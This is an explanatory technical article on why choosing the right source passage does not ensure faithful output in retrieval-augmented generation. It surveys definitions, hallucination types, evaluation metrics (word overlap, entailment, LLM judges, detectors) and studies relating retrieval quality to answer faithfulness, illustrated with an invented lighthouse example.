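# Why choosing the right source does not guarantee a faithful response in grounded text generation

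## What is a grounded response, and what makes it faithful?

In grounded text generation, a language model writes from a supplied text instead of from memory alone. For example, a help desk chatbot answers from the product manual, and a search engine writes a paragraph from the pages it has found. Most of these systems work in two steps. A *selector* searches a collection for a passage that suits the conversation, and a *generator*, which is the language model, writes a response from the conversation and the passage. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. For example, the selector can find the right passage and the response can still get the date wrong.

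### The two steps

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, set the design out as a pair of probabilities. Write x for the input (a question, or the conversation so far), z for a passage and y for the response. The selector computes p(z | x), the probability that passage z is the one to use. In their system one network turned the question into a vector, another had already done the same for 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia, and the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's came out on top. The generator then writes y one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and each token depends on everything before it:

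p(y | x, z) = p(y₁ | x, z) × p(y₂ | x, z, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, z, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the passage is "The Harwick lighthouse was built in 1884 and is 31 metres tall", and someone asks when the lighthouse was built. Once the generator has produced "It was built in", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If training has gone well, the passage makes 1884 far more likely than any alternative. But 1848 still has a small probability, and if the generator produces it, it conditions all the later tokens on that wrong year.

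The formula does not require y to agree with z. It only makes the probabilities depend on the passage, which Lewis and colleagues joined with the question into a single string of text. The same probabilities also depend on what the generator learned in training, which they call its parametric memory. On a standard set of factual questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have rested on clues in the passages, and others presumably came from parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, and for answering trivia it is one. But when the response needs to follow the passage, parametric memory is a second source that always influences it.

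The Harwick lighthouse is invented, so no model could have learned about it in training. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tests generators on fictional companies, products and people for the same reason.

### From the Wizard of Wikipedia to retrieval-augmented generation

Much of the early work on the problem concerned conversation, and its standard dataset was *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). Pairs of crowdworkers each chatted about one of 1,365 topics, from Gouda cheese to Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner and saw only the chat. The other, the wizard, also saw text from Wikipedia. At each turn a search engine gave the wizard about 61 candidate sentences, drawn from the article on the topic and from articles matching the last two turns. The wizard clicked the sentence that best suited what they wanted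 to say, or "no sentence used" (6.2% of the time), and then typed a reply. Wizards were told to work the sentence into an engaging reply rather than parrot it. The dataset contains 22,311 conversations. The aim was to replace the human wizard with a model that also picks a sentence and then replies.

Some of the human replies stay close to the source. Told that the apprentice is a lifeguard, one wizard used a sentence about lifeguard services that also carry out mountain rescues, and mentioned having heard of lifeguards helping in such emergencies. Other replies go beyond the source. Asked whether armadillos come from a Spanish-speaking part of the world, another wizard replied that they are most commonly found in North, Central and South America. The matching Wikipedia sentence is about only one species, the nine-banded armadillo, and doesn't include "most commonly". *On the Origin of Hallucinations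 in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) reports material from beyond the source in more than 60% of the human replies checked.

The present-day counterpart is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, named after the title of the 2020 paper. In the usual arrangement, as Itai and colleagues describe it, a small model turns the user's question into a search query, a retriever returns a set of text chunks, and the generator receives an instruction, the question and all the chunks at once. Some chunks contain evidence for an answer, while others only share keywords with the question. A RAG generator therefore usually has to do some of the selecting itself, unlike the generator in a one-sentence dialogue system. Even when the right passage is retrieved, the generator can receive it along with seven wrong ones.

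### Faithful, factual, relevant, correct

A response is *faithful* when the supplied passages support every claim in it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) introduced a widely used test of support, in which we put "according to the passage" in front of a claim and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree. The listener judges what the sentence means in its context. In a chat about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Plain inference also counts as support. A passage giving Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the claim, even though the number 25 isn't in the passage. By the same rule, the Harwick passage supports "the lighthouse dates from the nineteenth century".

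Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test. A claim is *factual* if it is true of the world, regardless of what the passage contains. If the year in the Harwick passage is a typo and the tower was actually built in 1894, then "It was built in 1884" is faithful but not factual.

A response is *relevant* when it addresses what the other person asked or said, and *correct* when it gives the right answer to the question. The example question in the table is "When was the Harwick lighthouse built?" We assume that the passages are accurate and that the lighthouse admits visitors. In the last row, the selector has mistakenly chosen a passage about a different lighthouse, at Penmarrow, which dates from 1902.

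| Passage supplied | Reply | Faithful | Factual | Relevant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick | "It was built in 1884." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Harwick | "It was built in 1848." | no | no | yes | no |
| Harwick | "It was built in 1884, and it is open to visitors." | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Penmarrow | "The Penmarrow lighthouse was built in 1902." | yes | yes | no | no |

The Penmarrow reply is faithful only because it names its lighthouse. If the generator had written "It was built in 1902", a reader would take "it" to mean Harwick, and the Penmarrow passage does not support that claim. In many errors that people blame on the selector, the selector chose the wrong passage and the generator also attached the passage's contents to the wrong thing.

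In annotating real dialogue, Dziri and colleagues label a reply "uncooperative" when the source fully supports it but it does not fit the conversation. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) point out a similar problem in question answering, where a generator may pick the wrong name out of several in a passage.

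Fadeeva and colleagues also show how often claims can be factual without being faithful. They had four small models write long answers to 76 questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages, split the answers into single claims, and labelled each claim for truth and for support from the passages. Around 90% of the claims were true, but the passages supported only 35% to 45% of them. The gap doesn't indicate what would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers prompted the models to take half their claims from their own knowledge. Still, checking only for truth would have passed nearly all the claims, including most of those the passages didn't support.

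### Contradictions and unsupported additions

Given a consistent passage, any claim falls into one of three categories. The claim is faithful if the passage implies it. It is a *contradiction*, like 1848, if the passage implies that it is false, and an *unsupported addition*, like the remark about visitors, if the passage implies neither.

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same division when they had annotators label almost 18,000 responses from six models, and split each kind into evident and subtle cases. Contradictions are often small. In one example, the source passages recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and gave weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for pictures, but the model's response gave weeks 20 to 32 as the best time. Annotators can miss such errors. Another source reported 100 sick people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, which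 the response changed to "100 passengers and 5 crew". *RAGTruth*'s annotators missed this error, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) identified it in a second round of labelling.

Additions were considerably more common than contradictions in Niu and colleagues' data. For example, a model describing a restaurant would say that it takes credit cards when the record had no entry for this. Some models treated an empty field as a "no".

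Other papers classify errors differently, and their categories do not match contradiction, addition and omission one to one. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations by where their material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source, while extrinsic ones bring in material from elsewhere. One of the paper's intrinsic examples describes a politician as a "former" mayoral candidate, which the article does not confirm. Its words come from the article, but by the logical test it could count as an addition. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) lists ignoring, distorting and overgeneralising as ways a generator may mishandle the evidence it is given. These describe how an error arises, and the resulting error is still a contradiction, an addition or an omission.

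Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Niu and colleagues count it as a hallucination because models often get detailed facts wrong and their stored knowledge goes out of date, though they tag possibly true additions so that others can decide differently. Fadeeva and colleagues hold that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the passages lack it. Maynez and colleagues also defend true background knowledge in summaries, since a good sports report depends on it. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the systems they tested were erroneous, which weakens the case for trusting a generator to supply that knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since 2020, but someone who has only the Harwick passage still cannot tell whether the lighthouse is open to visitors, and so cannot tell a true addition from a false one. That is a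 good reason to call both unfaithful and to keep "factual" for the separate question of truth.

The line between inference and addition is also blurred. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe an article reporting that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket. A summary changed wearing the jacket to winning the Masters Tournament. Readers who follow golf will accept the change, but others have to look up what the jacket means. Ding and colleagues created a separate class for claims that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. About 9% of the model-written sentences they examined were in this class. Their definition also covers a true remark about visitors to the lighthouse, although the remark interprets nothing in the passage. Disagreement over how to count these claims can shift a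 measured rate of unfaithfulness by several percentage points without any change in the model.

A response can leave out information and still be faithful. "It was built in 1884" omits the height, but the passage still supports the claim it makes. If the user had asked for both the date and the height, the reply would be incomplete, which is why some evaluations score completeness separately. An omission makes a response unfaithful when it changes a claim. If a passage restricted visits to August, "it is open to visitors" would drop the restriction and assert more than the passage supports.

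*Abstention*, declining to answer because the passages do not support an answer, is a separate case. "I can't tell from this" makes no claim about the lighthouse, so it cannot be unfaithful. It is the right response if the user asks about opening hours, which the passages don't give. If the user asks for the year, abstaining fails to use a good passage, but it does not give the user an unsupported date such as 1848.

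### Gold passages and sufficient context

To test what a generator does with the right passage, researchers need a *gold passage*, which is the one a dataset marks as right. In Wizard of Wikipedia, it is the sentence the human wizard clicked. Dinan and colleagues ran their models once with the sentence the selector chose and once with the gold sentence. Any errors made with the gold sentence can't come from the selector.

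A "gold" passage is one that somebody chose, however, and it may not contain what the response needs. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that even gold documents vary in how much they reveal about the question, and that researchers use "relevant" for anything from a passage containing the answer to one on the same topic. They propose the term *sufficient context* instead, and call a context sufficient for a question if there is some plausible answer given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for "What country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

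The definition doesn't refer to the true answer, so a context can be sufficient but wrong. The Harwick passage would still be sufficient for the question about the date if its year were mistyped. It is insufficient for a question about visitors, and the Penmarrow passage is insufficient for any question about Harwick. Since the test doesn't require the true answer, a system can apply it while running, before deciding whether to respond. The test suits questions better than chat. If an apprentice says "I love lighthouses", there is no definite answer for a passage to contain, and the wizard's click is the best marker available. Joren and colleagues used the test to separate selection errors from generation errors, and found many generation errors.

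### Why selection got the early attention

Because the wizard's click defines the gold sentence, selection accuracy is easy to measure as the share of turns on which the selector picks the same sentence as the wizard. On topics that also appeared in the training data, Dinan and colleagues reported 2.7% for random choice, 5.8% for a simple word-overlap search and 25.5% for their best model. They called it vital to maximise the selector's performance, since the generator has to work with whatever the selector chooses. *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues* (Sun, Ren and Ren, 2023) describes selection as the key to the whole task, and *Well Begun is Half Done* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as critical. Sun and colleagues reported 34.2% accuracy for their own system, compared with 25.5% to 32.9% for ten earlier systems from 2020 to 2022.

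The concern was reasonable, since a generator that receives only the Penmarrow passage cannot support a date for Harwick. The score can understate how often the selected sentence is suitable, because several of the 61 candidates may suit a turn equally well but only one counts as correct. It also measures only the choice of sentence, not the generator's reply. The dataset contains the reply the wizard typed, but no label for whether each claim in that reply follows from the chosen sentence. Judging that requires a person or a program to compare the two texts claim by claim.

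## How is faithfulness to a source measured?

A faithfulness measure has to compare the reply with the passage, but the usual scores for selectors don't use the reply. *Recall@k* is the share of the gold passages that appear in the selector's top k results. *Hit rate* is the share of questions with at least one gold passage in the top k, and *precision* is the share of the selected passages that are gold. Suppose the selector returns five passages, including the Harwick passage, which is the only gold one. Recall@5 is 1, the question counts as a hit, and precision is 0.2. All three stay the same whether the generator writes 1884 or 1848. *Diverse and Faithful Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Sequential Posterior Inference* (2023) therefore reports selection accuracy and the faithfulness of the replies separately.

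### Word overlap

The cheapest measures count shared words. *Knowledge-F1*, a common choice in dialogue research, combines P, the share of the reply's words that are in the passage, with R, the share of the passage's words that are in the reply:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The passage "The Harwick lighthouse was built in 1884 and is 31 metres tall" has twelve words. The reply "It was built in 1884" has five, four of which appear in the passage, so P = 4/5, R = 4/12 and F1 = 0.47. The table scores four more replies against the same passage.

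| Reply | Faithful | F1 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was built in 1884." | yes | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| "It was built in 1848." | no | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "It was built in 1884, and it is open to visitors." | no | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| "The Harwick lighthouse was built in 1848 and is 31 metres tall." | no | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "It dates from the nineteenth century." | yes | 0.11 | 0.17 |

A reply with the wrong year scores highest because its other eleven words match the passage. The remark about visitors raises F1 from 0.47 to 0.52 because "and" and "is" happen to be in the passage. The reply about the nineteenth century scores lowest, even though it follows from the passage.

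*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) argues that F1 also penalises an answer for leaving things out, even though it need not repeat the whole passage. Using P alone removes that penalty, but the answer with the wrong year still ranks first. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) reports P but relies more on human ratings. Its models were steered with the same automatic measures, which gave them an advantage on those scores.

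Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't solve the problem. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts about similar things get similar vectors. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, linked each sentence of an answer to the passages with similar vectors and trained a classifier on the pattern of links. On 875 answers from *RAGTruth*, the classifier ranked an unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a faithful one 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's unfaithful answers looked better supported than its faithful ones, though only about six were unfaithful. One of these, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got the highest possible score because its phrasing closely followed the passages, although it added something they didn't contain.

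### Entailment

A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the passage is the premise and a claim is the hypothesis, these outcomes correspond to a faithful claim, a contradiction and an unsupported addition. A good NLI model should reject "1848" and accept "the nineteenth century", cases that word overlap gets wrong.

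If an NLI model takes the whole reply "It was built in 1884, and it is open to visitors" as one hypothesis, the right label is "neither", even though the passage supports half of the reply. A model given only the passage and the reply also can't check whether the reply answers the user's question. Given the Penmarrow passage, it will accept "It was built in 1902" even if the question was about Harwick. Fadeeva and colleagues put the question in front of a short answer before scoring it, which can help the model catch this mismatch. Performance also depends on the training data. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that the standard training sets transferred poorly when researchers first tried NLI on summaries in 2019.

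Support can also be partial. Fadeeva and colleagues use AlignScore, a small model trained to score how well a text supports a claim. According to one of their passages, most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. The generator produced the claim that this period is the best time to harvest, which scored 0.61. More than 40% of the claims they scored fell between 0.1 and 0.9, so many verdicts depend on the threshold the researcher chooses.

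### Claim-splitting, judges and trained detectors

A common way to score a reply that is only partly supported is to have a language model rewrite it as separate claims that make sense on their own, such as "The Harwick lighthouse was built in 1884" and "The Harwick lighthouse is open to visitors". In response to a second prompt, a language model called the judge decides whether the passages support each claim. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported, so this reply gets 1/2 and "It was built in 1848" gets 0.

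The score depends on how the splitter rewrites each claim. If it turns the Penmarrow reply's "it" into "the Penmarrow lighthouse", the error disappears before the claim reaches the judge. An error also lowers the score less in a long reply, because one wrong date among ten claims still leaves 0.9. And because the judge has parametric knowledge, it may accept a true remark about visitors that the passage doesn't contain.

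Trained detectors are smaller models that learn from labelled examples to score a passage and a response together. Some return one score for the whole response. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* points out that such a score doesn't locate the error. Others highlight the suspicious words, such as "1848", but don't show which part of the passage conflicts with them.

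A detector also learns the kind of error in its training examples, and many datasets contain errors that a model was asked to produce. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector on one such dataset and got an F1 of 99.6%. F1 here combines the share of flags that are right and the share of errors found. The same approach got 66% to 69% on two datasets of errors that models had made unprompted, which is the relevant result for a deployed system.

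### Human marking

Researchers check all these methods against human judgments. In the most detailed annotation, people mark the exact words that the passage doesn't support. Here they would mark "1848" in one reply and "it is open to visitors" in another. The work is slow when the sources are long, and annotators can easily miss two swapped digits.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. When two annotators each checked 100 claims for Fadeeva and colleagues, they agreed on whether the source supported the claim in 78% of cases and on whether the claim was true in 87%. Because some agreement happens by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.59 for support and 0.55 for truth. It was lower for truth, despite the higher raw agreement, because nearly all the claims were true, so the annotators would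 often have agreed by chance.

Many datasets contain only one verdict per text, and these verdicts are too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models label every sentence in four sets of summaries and compared the labels with human verdicts on the whole summaries. On two of the sets, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence labels more closely than the worst label, whichever model did the labelling. On the other two, this held for three of the models.

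Zhang and colleagues then found that all five models had flagged a sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had passed, depending on the set. A reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences and found 61 unsupported. A detector that catches these unsupported sentences will therefore lose points for disagreeing with the human label.

### How closely do detectors and judges agree with people?

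The broadest comparison comes from Vectara, a company that runs a public leaderboard of how often models make unsupported claims. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested seven trained detectors and six language-model judges on four sets of human-labeled summaries. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful ones passed, so guessing scores 50%.

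GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, when it read each summary whole. The detector behind Vectara's leaderboard got 67.1% when it checked claims one at a time and 65.8% on whole summaries. Splitting summaries into claims improved results for four of the seven trained detectors and worsened them for the other three. On FaithBench, a set built from articles on which detectors often disagreed, no method got above 68.8%.

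Tamber and colleagues improved on this by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article, along with their human annotations. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, flagged 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and passed 176 of 203 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The method only works for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

The 84% figure also excludes summaries whose only fault was an addition supported by general knowledge. The judge passed 50 of these 84 summaries, so it missed most errors like adding a true remark about visitors that isn't in the source. When Tamber and colleagues counted these summaries and the unclear cases as errors, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%.

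These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and studies with newer ones are small. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for faithfulness. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.96 and with a GPT-5.1 judge's at a little over 0.77. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. Answers were scored out of 2 for support from the source, and the average was 1.67 from a GPT-5.4 judge and 1.63 from people, but kappa on individual answers was only 0.40. Averages can match when the judge is too strict on some answers and too lenient on others, so a judge may be reliable enough to compare two systems but not to assess a single answer. Because a judge's labels are not human labels, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used judges from three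 model families and measured how far they agreed.

### Scoring truth and support separately

FRANQ, a method from Fadeeva and colleagues, uses support as a step towards estimating whether a claim is true:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true, if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true, if unsupported)

AlignScore provides the first estimate, the probability of support. For long answers, the second estimate comes from the probability the generator gave to the claim's words with the passages in its input. The third comes from the probability it gives to the same words without the passages, which indicates how strongly its parametric knowledge favours the claim. A few hundred labelled claims are enough to calibrate the second and third estimates.

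Suppose the remark about visitors has a 0.1 probability of being supported by the passage, and its probability of being true is 0.95 if supported and 0.7 if unsupported. FRANQ's estimate that the remark is true is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.73. FRANQ therefore rates the remark as probably true, though the passage very likely doesn't support it.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on long answers from four small models. By one measure, some version of FRANQ identified false claims best for all four. By PR-AUC, which rewards ranking false claims at the top, FRANQ scored highest for three models and a simpler score did better for the fourth. Some of the margins were small. For the smallest Llama model, FRANQ's PR-AUC was 0.140 and the best rival's was 0.124, where a random order would get about 0.06. AlignScore alone got only 0.075, even though it ranked a random pair of supported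 and unsupported claims correctly 86% of the time. Most of the unsupported claims in this dataset were true, so lack of support barely helped identify false ones. FRANQ suits someone who wants true answers from any source, but a help desk that must stick to its manual needs the support score by itself.

### Support and use

Suppose a passage states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and a model answers "Berlin". The passage supports the answer, so the answer is faithful even if the model recalled it from memory. None of the measures above can show whether the model used the passage. This matters when a source changes, because a model whose remembered answer matches this year's manual may give the same answer after the manual is revised.

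In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model cites documents it didn't rely on. They gave Command-R+, a model trained for RAG, real search questions with five retrieved documents each, and it answered with citations. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, added that phrase to the end of a document the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again.

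In one example from Wallat and colleagues, a model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. They added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that text alongside the two genuine sources. They counted only cases in which the new answer contained the same phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Model cited it |
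|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 936 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but never cited | 476 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 55% |

For each case in which the model had cited the altered document, a control run gave it only that document. It produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of these runs, compared with at least 30% when it had the sources it originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

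Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are attached after the fact, but their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, and those documents were deliberately designed to attract citations. A document about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" also looks like weak evidence for the answer, so the 12% for unrelated documents is less ambiguous. In the Nixon example, the model may have taken the answer from the two genuine sources and added the third citation because the name matched. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough to attract a citation.

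Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to fix this problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained with such rewards against the models they started from, on four datasets. The rewards did not depend on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no clear change, and in the twelfth the trained agent was 3 percentage points worse.

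Another approach is to remove the passage and see what changes. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, keeps the reply fixed and has a language model, the scorer, compute the probability of each token twice, once with the passages and once without. The score for a sentence is the average of

log p(token, with passages) − log p(token, without passages)

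and a low score marks the sentence as suspicious. Suppose the passage raises the probability of "1884" from 0.005 to 0.9 and leaves the other four words of the reply unchanged. The year contributes 5.2, and the average over five words is about 1.0. If the passage lowers "1848" from 0.005 to 0.002, the average is about −0.2, and the test flags the reply. "It was built in 1884, and it is open to visitors" gets about 0.5 if the words about visitors don't react at all, so the supported year partly hides the addition.

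Bouke tested the score on *RAGTruth* with six scorers. It ranked an unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a supported one 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the best of the trained fact-checkers and 85% for a language-model judge. With the smallest scorer, the test used about 1/47 as much computation as the judge. Bouke also removed one chunk of the context at a time to find the chunk each sentence depended on most. Annotators found that this chunk at least partly supported the sentence for 82.5% of 120 supported sentences.

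Dependence on the passages still isn't the same as support. A supported sentence's score barely depends on the passages if the scorer has already learned the fact, and on a set of short factual answers the test was right only 60% of the time. An unsupported sentence's score can depend strongly on the passages because they share its topic. The test also doesn't measure how the generator used the passages, since the scorers were different models from the ones that wrote the replies. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead changes activations in the citing model itself to find which components influence its citations.

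## Do responses improve when the selection of sources improves?

Suppose a selector picks the right passage with probability s. Suppose also that the generator's responses are faithful 92% of the time when it receives the right passage and 80% of the time when it receives a wrong one. These figures are only illustrative. The overall share of faithful responses is

0.92 × s + 0.80 × (1 − s) = 0.80 + 0.12 × s

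Some of these responses are faithful to the wrong passage, like the reply that gives the date of the Penmarrow lighthouse to someone who asked about Harwick. The share of responses that are faithful to the right passage is 0.92 × s.

| Probability of the right passage (s) | Faithful | Faithful and based on the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.872 | 0.552 |
| 0.9 | 0.908 | 0.828 |
| 1.0 | 0.920 | 0.920 |

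When the share of cases in which the selector picks the right source rises from 60% to 90%, the share of responses that both use the right source and are faithful to it rises by 27.6 percentage points, but overall faithfulness rises by only 3.6 points. Even with a perfect selector, 8% of responses would be unfaithful.

Faithfulness changes so little because any change in s is multiplied by the difference between the faithfulness rates with right and wrong passages, 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. That difference can be negative. For example, if the generator often writes "I can't tell from this" when it receives a wrong passage, 97% of its responses to wrong passages might be faithful. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 would then lower overall faithfulness from 0.940 to 0.925, although the system would answer many more questions.

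Better selection also changes what causes the remaining failures. With the original figures and s = 0.6, 44.8% of responses are unfaithful or rest on a wrong passage. The generator had the right passage and departed from it in only about a ninth of these failures. At s = 0.9, failures drop to 17.2% of responses, and the generator had the right passage in about two fifths of them.

The calculation assumes that the two faithfulness rates stay the same when the selector changes. They may not, because the wrong passages that a better selector picks may look more like the right one. Researchers measure the actual effect by changing the selector and keeping the generator fixed.

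### Booking systems and web search

*Retrieval-Generation Alignment for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment of this kind, on systems that help people book places such as hotels. Six retrievers searched a database of 223 records. The weakest, which matched words, had a Recall@7 of 75.5%, four others scored between 88.7% and 93.0%, and an "oracle" scored 100%. Three generators (ChatGPT, Q-TOD and FiD) then wrote responses from the retrieved records. The researchers compared details in these responses, such as addresses and prices, with those in the dataset's human-written replies.

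The scores didn't rise steadily with recall. Q-TOD and FiD even scored lower with the oracle's records than with a weak retriever's. The oracle supplied the small set of records, usually seven, that the dataset attaches to each conversation. The set always includes the right record, but the others relate to the same user's request and are probably hard to tell apart from it, which would help explain the lower scores.

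Shen and colleagues give a similar explanation for the overall pattern. Two guesthouses might share an area, a price range and a star rating, and differ only in name, address and phone number. The generator learns from reference responses that consist mostly of ordinary words, so little of its training teaches it to tell such records apart. The researchers based this hypothesis on reading examples and did not test it separately.

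Their remedy was to label each record passed to the generator with its rank, the retriever's confidence in it, and whether the conversation had already mentioned it. In one version the label was a phrase such as "The top-1 recalled". With labels, response quality followed retrieval quality more closely. Their smaller systems scored 50.4 to 51.4 for correct details, while a larger version of Q-TOD scored 46.7 despite a retriever with slightly higher recall. The labels make the generator more likely to use the top-ranked record, which was the right one about 81% of the time. When the ranking is wrong, they presumably make an error more likely.

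The same researchers also trained the retriever and the generator together, so that the retriever learned which records made the reference response more probable. This helped a little. Without it, Recall@7 fell from about 92.6% to 91.4%, and the score for details fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

None of these scores measures faithfulness. A response that accurately describes the wrong guesthouse gets a low score even though it is faithful.

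A study of web search found a clearer benefit from better selection. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, measured how much the retrieved passages improved an answer over what the model wrote without them:

utility = (score with passages − score without) / score without

The score measured how close in meaning the answer was to the most similar passage that human assessors had judged relevant. On one set of 43 questions, Llama-3-8B, a small model, scored 0.643 without passages. Adding five passages from BM25, a standard word-matching search, raised the score by 10% (a utility of 0.100), to about 0.707.

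On a set of 6,980 questions, five BM25 passages had a utility of 0.062. Utility rose to 0.094 when a neural reranker, MonoT5, re-ordered the search results and supplied its own top five. For two smaller sets, of 43 and 54 questions, Tian and colleagues could also supply only passages that assessors had judged relevant. Under their broader definition of relevance, MonoT5 never did significantly worse than this ideal selection. They conclude that, past some point, more relevant passages add little. But with so few questions, the tests could easily miss a real difference, and under a stricter definition of relevance, three of eight comparisons found a significant difference.

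The relation was weaker for individual questions. Questions whose passages were more relevant tended to show higher utility, but the correlation was small and shrank as the number of passages grew. Some questions gained little from highly relevant passages, and none gained much from irrelevant ones. Relevant passages therefore seem necessary for a large improvement but don't guarantee it.

This score doesn't measure faithfulness either. The model was prompted to use its own knowledge as well as the passages, and an answer with 1848 instead of 1884 would still be very similar to the right passage.

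### Measuring faithfulness directly

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured faithfulness across several ways of retrieving passages. The averages ranged only from 0.893 to 0.902, with overlapping confidence intervals. The paper attributes these stable scores to the prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages and to point out when they were insufficient. This is plausible because a model that follows the instruction will abstain when it gets a wrong passage, which brings the two rates in the opening calculation closer together.

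However, the scoring tool only penalised claims that contradicted the passages. When the researchers supplied no passages, the faithfulness score rose to 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. An unsupported remark, such as the one that the Harwick lighthouse is open to visitors, would pass this test. The result is good evidence that the retrieval method barely affected contradictions, but it is not evidence about unsupported additions.

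*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports the reverse experiment, in which the generator changed from GPT-5.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the retrieved documents, the prompt and the judge stayed the same. Faithfulness rose for all four pipelines tested. With either generator, the two agent-based pipelines were no more faithful than a simpler one that answered directly.

An average can also stay the same while many individual answers change, if some become more faithful and others less so. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to assess 300 answers for faithfulness. Judging the same inputs again on the same day changed 12% of the verdicts, while replacing the retriever's embedding model changed 41%. Many of the changes after the replacement may be right, since the new retriever led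 to different passages and answers in 94% of cases.

The same study gives a reason to score competing selectors at the same time. When the researchers repeated the judging eleven weeks later on identical inputs, the verdicts were 15 percentage points more lenient, a far larger difference than the 0.9-point range across the biomedical retrieval methods.

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built a system that answers questions about AI policy from 947 laws, standards and similar documents. Further training of the retriever raised its Recall@5 from 0.22 to between 0.27 and 0.30, but answer accuracy with the same small generator, Mistral-7B, fell from 0.605 to 0.580. On 300 questions, a drop of this size could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement. Better selection may also make the remaining errors more convincing.

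Some questions concerned policies too recent to be in the collection, so no retriever could find the right passage. The retriever often returned related but outdated documents, which the generator could treat as evidence. For other questions, the retriever returned a similarly worded policy from the wrong country, and the generator sometimes attributed its contents to the country in the question. This is the same error as using the Penmarrow passage to write "It was built in 1902" about Harwick.

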